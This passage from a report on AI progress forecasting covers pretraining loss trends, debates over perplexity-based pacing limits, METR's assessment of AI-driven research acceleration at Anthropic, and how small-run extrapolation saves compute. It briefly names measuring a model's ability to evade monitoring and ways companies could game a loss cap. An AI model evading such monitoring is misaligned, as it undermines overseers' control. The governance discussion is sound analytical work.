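gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller account and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so improvements piled up without reaching a finished model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its problems solved, OpenAI could also use computing capacity that had been waiting for a larger run. gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates for the largest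 runs are three to four months, so there was time for one more big run, or several that overlapped.

On this account, it makes sense to extrapolate the average rate across the slow and fast periods. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's old rate and about a quarter of its new one.

The measurement may exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,100 tokens and the new one into 1,000. If a model's total loss on the file is 1,000 with either tokenizer, its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.00, even though it predicts the file equally well. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse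 than they were, and the graph would look too flat before 2026. This wouldn't explain the drop during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

The held-out text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The text is all code, so training on more code would lower this loss in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models with public weights. Their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and using one rather than another hardly changed his results. It is unknown whether this holds for OpenAI's models.

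Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, gives the best evidence so far. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's account for a good part of the break, since a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. Faster research or larger runs may also have contributed, because Anthropic's loss still seems to have sped up modestly. The next year of data should help separate these explanations, since clearing a backlog would speed up progress only once.

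### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan (2026) published that curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, along with a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss describes the base model, so it can't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds later.

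The table gives his examples as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them. The capability index is Anthropic's version of ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
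| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

(The Claude losses come from Anthropic's own code and can't be compared with OpenAI's.)

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by 0.002 and the index by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Ranking these models by loss would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 above o3, and even a perfect forecast of o3's loss would have been almost no help in predicting its index score.

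This is consistent with the two-step forecasts that go from loss to benchmark score. The model ladder, for example, could use a single curve of score against loss because all its models were base models with the same architecture and training data. Reinforcement learning moves a model off that curve, by an amount that depends on how much of this training the model gets and how well it works. The loss still helps to forecast the score before reinforcement learning. Forecasting the score afterward also requires something like the fitted reinforcement learning curves, which have problems of their own.

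Even for base models, it is hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but it learned this by training the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress the loss misses. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

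ECI = constant + b · (base-model loss) + c · (release date)

with the losses adjusted so that different tokenizers were comparable. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

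The formula describes these models well, with an R² of 0.90, but Ivanov fitted it to all 19 and didn't test it on later ones. The release date also stands in for everything besides the loss that improved over those 18 months, including longer reasoning and better post-training. Ivanov doubts whether the figure would apply to the leading closed models.

### A steady index and a broken loss curve

In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast as before, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that time. If a lower loss makes a model more capable, both indices should have started rising faster too.

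METR researchers proposed an answer in a note of 5 December, Techkoll reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use additional output tokens, such as to reason for longer or check their work. Both indices let a model choose how much to write, so an improvement in either ability raises its score. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of output before 2026 and more from pretraining since then, while improving at a similar overall pace throughout.

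As an invented example, suppose output use adds 14 points a year and pretraining adds 2, and later output use adds 4 and pretraining adds 12. The index rises by 16 points a year in both periods. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is consistent with this explanation, since o3 reasons at length and gained 22 points at almost the same loss. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the note had less review than METR's reports usually get. One test would be to score all the models with the same short limit on output. If the explanation is right, the break should then appear in the scores too.

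The explanation also matters for forecasts because a smooth index can be the sum of two trends that happen to balance. The index will stop being smooth when one of those trends speeds up or ends.

### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, set by "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. Loss is practical for this purpose because a company can usually forecast it from small runs, and so know before a large run starts whether the result would break the limit.

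Kaplan sees three drawbacks to the limit, according to oaoage's summary. It would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could change the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would rather track several measures together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others.

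The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki's proposal mentions other measurements, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he raises himself. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Kaplan accepts loss as a useful measure but objects to relying on it alone.

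Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it. They still support the proposal because they think a delay would be worthwhile and the rules could improve over time.

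Based on Ivanov's estimate, the best open models would gain roughly 14 points in two years instead of 27 if the loss stopped falling and everything else went on as before. A cap would therefore at most halve the pace. The real effect would probably be smaller, since companies would move researchers and compute to uncapped kinds of training.

### How dated forecasts have done

Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, have underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise. One stretch of unexpectedly fast progress is enough to make a whole set of forecasts too low, so these underestimates don't show that the next set will be too low.

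Forecasts of practical work, by contrast, have been too high. Naam also compared *AI 2027*, an influential scenario from 2025, with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal work. The tasks that the scenario predicted models could do with 80 percent success were more than 110 times as long as those either company's models could do at that rate. The gap has also been widening, because the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

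## How much research time does extrapolation save?

Small runs can cut the compute needed to choose between methods by more than 80 percent, but they often save much less calendar time. How much they speed up AI research as a whole depends on how much the need to run experiments slows it down, and researchers disagree about that.

### Compute and calendar time

Suppose a full run takes 90 days. A small run with a thousandth of its compute would take about two hours on the same chips, but a small model can't use that many chips efficiently. It would take nine days on a hundredth of the chips, so the team saves 99.9 percent of the compute and 90 percent of the time.

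Forecasting from the early part of a run saves less time. ScaleRL's longest test made its forecast halfway through the run. In a 90-day run, a forecast at that point would come at most 45 days early. The forecast saves compute only if the team then stops the run. A team that needs the finished model still has to wait, although it can start planning the next run sooner.

Suppose a team has 16 candidate methods and a full run uses 100 units of compute. Testing all 16 in full takes 1,600 units. Training each for 5 percent of a full run takes 80 units, and running the best two in full takes another 200, for a total of 280.

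| Plan | Compute | Time with chips for one full run | Time with chips for 16 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in full | 1,600 | 1,440 days | 90 days |
| Short test of each, then the best two in full | 280 | 252 days | about 95 days |

A team that is short of chips saves more than three years by extrapolating from short tests. A team with plenty of chips saves the same amount of compute but gets the result a few days later.

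### The cost of rejecting the best candidate

The 280-unit plan saves 1,320 units if the best candidate is always among the two finalists. Suppose the team's later runs will need 16,000 units with the best candidate and 20,000 with another. Discarding the best candidate then adds 4,000 units, so the expected saving is 1,320 − 4,000q, where q is the chance of discarding it.

| Chance of discarding the best candidate | Expected saving |
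|---|---|
| 0% | 1,320 |
| 10% | 920 |
| 20% | 520 |
| 30% | 120 |
| 40% | −280 |

If the risk is above 33 percent, the team would do better to test everything in full. Including an extra finalist uses 100 units, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

In DataDecide, small runs picked the better of two datasets about 80 percent of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve and small runs are equally reliable here, the best of 16 candidates will fall outside the top two in the small runs' ranking about 30 percent of the time, and outside the top four about 12 percent of the time. Running four finalists instead of two therefore raises the expected saving from 120 units to 640, even though it uses more compute. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the best candidate is most likely to be missed when another is almost as good, and missing it then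 does little harm.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving drops candidates in several rounds instead of one. The team trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training of the rest, and repeats.

| Candidates left | Training completed by each | Compute added in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25% | 100 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 50 |
| 4 | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 |
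| 1 | 100% | 50 |

The total is 300 units if each run can continue from where it stopped. If the learning-rate schedule depends on the planned length of the run, every round has to restart from the beginning, and the total is 500 units.

The method uses little compute on poor candidates, but it can discard one that starts slowly. In the reinforcement learning example, the larger batch size took the lead only after about 38,000 GPU-hours. A search with full runs of 100,000 GPU-hours would make cuts at 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, so it could drop the larger batch size at any of the first three.

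*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by running successive halving several times with different initial run lengths. With the budgets above, it might start 16 candidates at 6.25 percent of a full run, 10 at 12.5 percent, 7 at 25 percent and 5 at 50 percent, and run 5 more in full. A slow starter survives if it is in one of the later groups. This protection takes a lot of compute. If every round restarts its runs from the beginning, the search uses about 2,300 units for 43 candidates, compared with 4,300 for testing them all in full.

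Li and colleagues report that Hyperband, their method for choosing training settings, can be more than ten times as fast as competing methods. Hyperband picks its candidates at random and doesn't learn from earlier ones. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a later version that uses past results to propose new candidates. In experiments by Falkner and colleagues, that version beat both random search and trying every setting on a grid.

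Successive halving and Hyperband rank candidates by their current scores, without forecasting their final scores. A team that has reference curves can rank by predicted final score instead and keep more of the candidates that improve slowly at first.

### When each experiment waits for the last

Research projects usually need several rounds of experiments, because each result affects what to try next. Suppose a project has six rounds, each with one week of design and coding and two weeks of running. The table shows what happens if AI makes the design and coding ten times as fast, if better forecasts cut the two weeks of running to half a week, or both.

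| Length of each run | Coding at the old speed | Coding ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 18 weeks | 12.6 weeks |
| Half a week | 9 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

Faster coding alone makes the project 1.4 times as fast, and shorter runs alone make it twice as fast. Together they make it five times as fast. Reliable short runs therefore become more valuable as AI takes over the coding.

Adding chips doesn't shorten a series of experiments that must run one after another. Trammell (2026) points out in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more compute lets a company run more experiments at once but doesn't make any one of them faster. Speeding up a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A good early forecast also helps, since the next experiment can start before the current one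 ends.

Trammell sees a similar limit on how many researchers a company can use productively at any given time, though better tools can raise it. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Standard economic models of research leave this limit out. Trammell doesn't claim that it will prevent very rapid progress, and says that hardly anyone has studied how fast it rises. One proposed test would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure when extra agents stop helping.

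### Researchers' estimates

The researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 expected a 900-fold increase in thinking to make progress only about 2 to 20 times as fast. The table gives their individual estimates. The two middle columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales | Gain from removing all bugs | Normal progress, and how long it would take |
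|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 10 years in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | more than from removing all bugs | 1.5 to 2 times | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 2 to 5 times | 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 15 to 20% | 5% | 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Researcher 5 expected little from smaller experiments but still thought progress could be five to ten times as fast, so other gains must account for most of that estimate. The interviewees also disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought good researchers were already close to the limit, because noisy results leave little to learn from past experiments. Another thought it would help a lot, because a few experiments are far more useful than the rest. The interviewees made all these guesses before today's research agents existed.

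In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert gives a different reason to expect slow acceleration. He thinks AI systems are good at improving narrow measures such as loss by trial and error, while important advances often come from exploring data, building intuition and taking a risk on a large run. In his group's work on the Tülu 3 model, a small set of synthetic instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily improving one score. He also expects companies to spend most of their scarce compute on fairly safe improvements to the next model rather than on open-ended research by AI.

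If Lambert is right, extrapolation will mostly speed up research that already has a good measure. A commenter on his post argues that forecasts of very fast progress, such as *AI 2027*, already account for messy research. In these forecasts, automating the coding gives a modest speedup, and larger speedups come only when AI can do the messy part too.

### Getting around the constraint

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, 10 million chip-years.

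| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers are all as good as the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one. The post argues that SlowCorp, which has much less time and labour than NormalCorp, would achieve much less, perhaps what NormalCorp does in a tenth of a year. If losing time and labour slows progress that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. The post's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

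One of several objections from readers was that some methods don't work at all in small models. Progress may therefore depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest ones, and that number hasn't grown along with total compute. The post's author doubted that experiments lose value so quickly as they get smaller. AutomatedCorp could also aim for a smaller final model, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments close to that size. That model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, a loss the author equates with a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The reader who raised the objection agreed that this could work.

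Another reader guessed, without inside knowledge, that companies test new training methods with at least 1/100 of the final run's compute before adopting them. At that lower limit, a company can run a hundred tests with the compute of one full run. Much smaller tests would save more compute, but they are more likely to miss a crossover.

A third reader thought the comparison was unfair to SlowCorp. Today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips, so a company that suddenly had 625,000 chips per researcher would waste most of them. If the field had developed with that ratio, it would have automated far more of its experiments. SlowCorp would then do better, which weakens the argument that AutomatedCorp would gain as much as SlowCorp loses.

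Someone also objected that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The author replied that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many researchers would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase already assumed. None of this shows how much more a researcher can learn from a fixed set of experiments by thinking longer, and one reader suspected that the returns are poor.

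AI can also speed up the existing research loop without having good ideas. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists tasks such as writing code, fixing failed jobs, spotting anomalies and watching runs for trouble. Developers can train AI to do these tasks because they give quick feedback, whereas it may take a long time to learn whether a research idea was good. Even so, AI's research judgment seems to be improving. An Anthropic essay cited in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that Anthropic's models picked the better next research step about 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent the previous November.

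### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside assessment so far of how fast research is moving inside a leading company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

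METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

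Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear obstacle to research speeding up further in the coming year. This is evidence that experiments aren't a hard limit in the near term, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions.

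Doubling overall progress with the same compute for experiments would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. Anthropic also reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) infers from this a speedup of more than 2 times from coding agents alone.

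Compute for experiments may not have stayed the same, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With fixed compute, researchers must be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. If compute for experiments also doubles, they only need to be twice as productive. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of the acceleration. His estimate depends on how much compute Anthropic added for experiments, which he infers from the company's incentives. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

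By the same rough formula, getting equally good information from half the compute per experiment makes progress 37 percent faster, because it is like doubling the compute. Going from 1,600 units to 280, as in the example with 16 candidates, would make progress 2.2 times as fast if every experiment allowed such a saving and nobody ever rejected the wrong candidate. But companies already screen ideas with small runs, so today's pace includes much of this gain, and only further improvements in forecasting would increase it.

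### Decisions that nobody has counted

No public study seems to have measured how often forecasts inside AI companies led to the right decision. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, told Air Street Press that the team's experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run, but he gave no success rate. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, though details of forecasts were among the redactions.

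Companies may not know how much research time extrapolation saves them. A full run exposes the mistake when a team promotes a bad idea, but a team that rejects a good idea usually never trains the full-size model that would have shown the error. A company could estimate how often it rejects good ideas by running a random sample of rejected ideas in full. In the example with 16 candidates, adding one such run would raise the total from 280 units to 380, still less than a quarter of what it would take to test all 16 in full.
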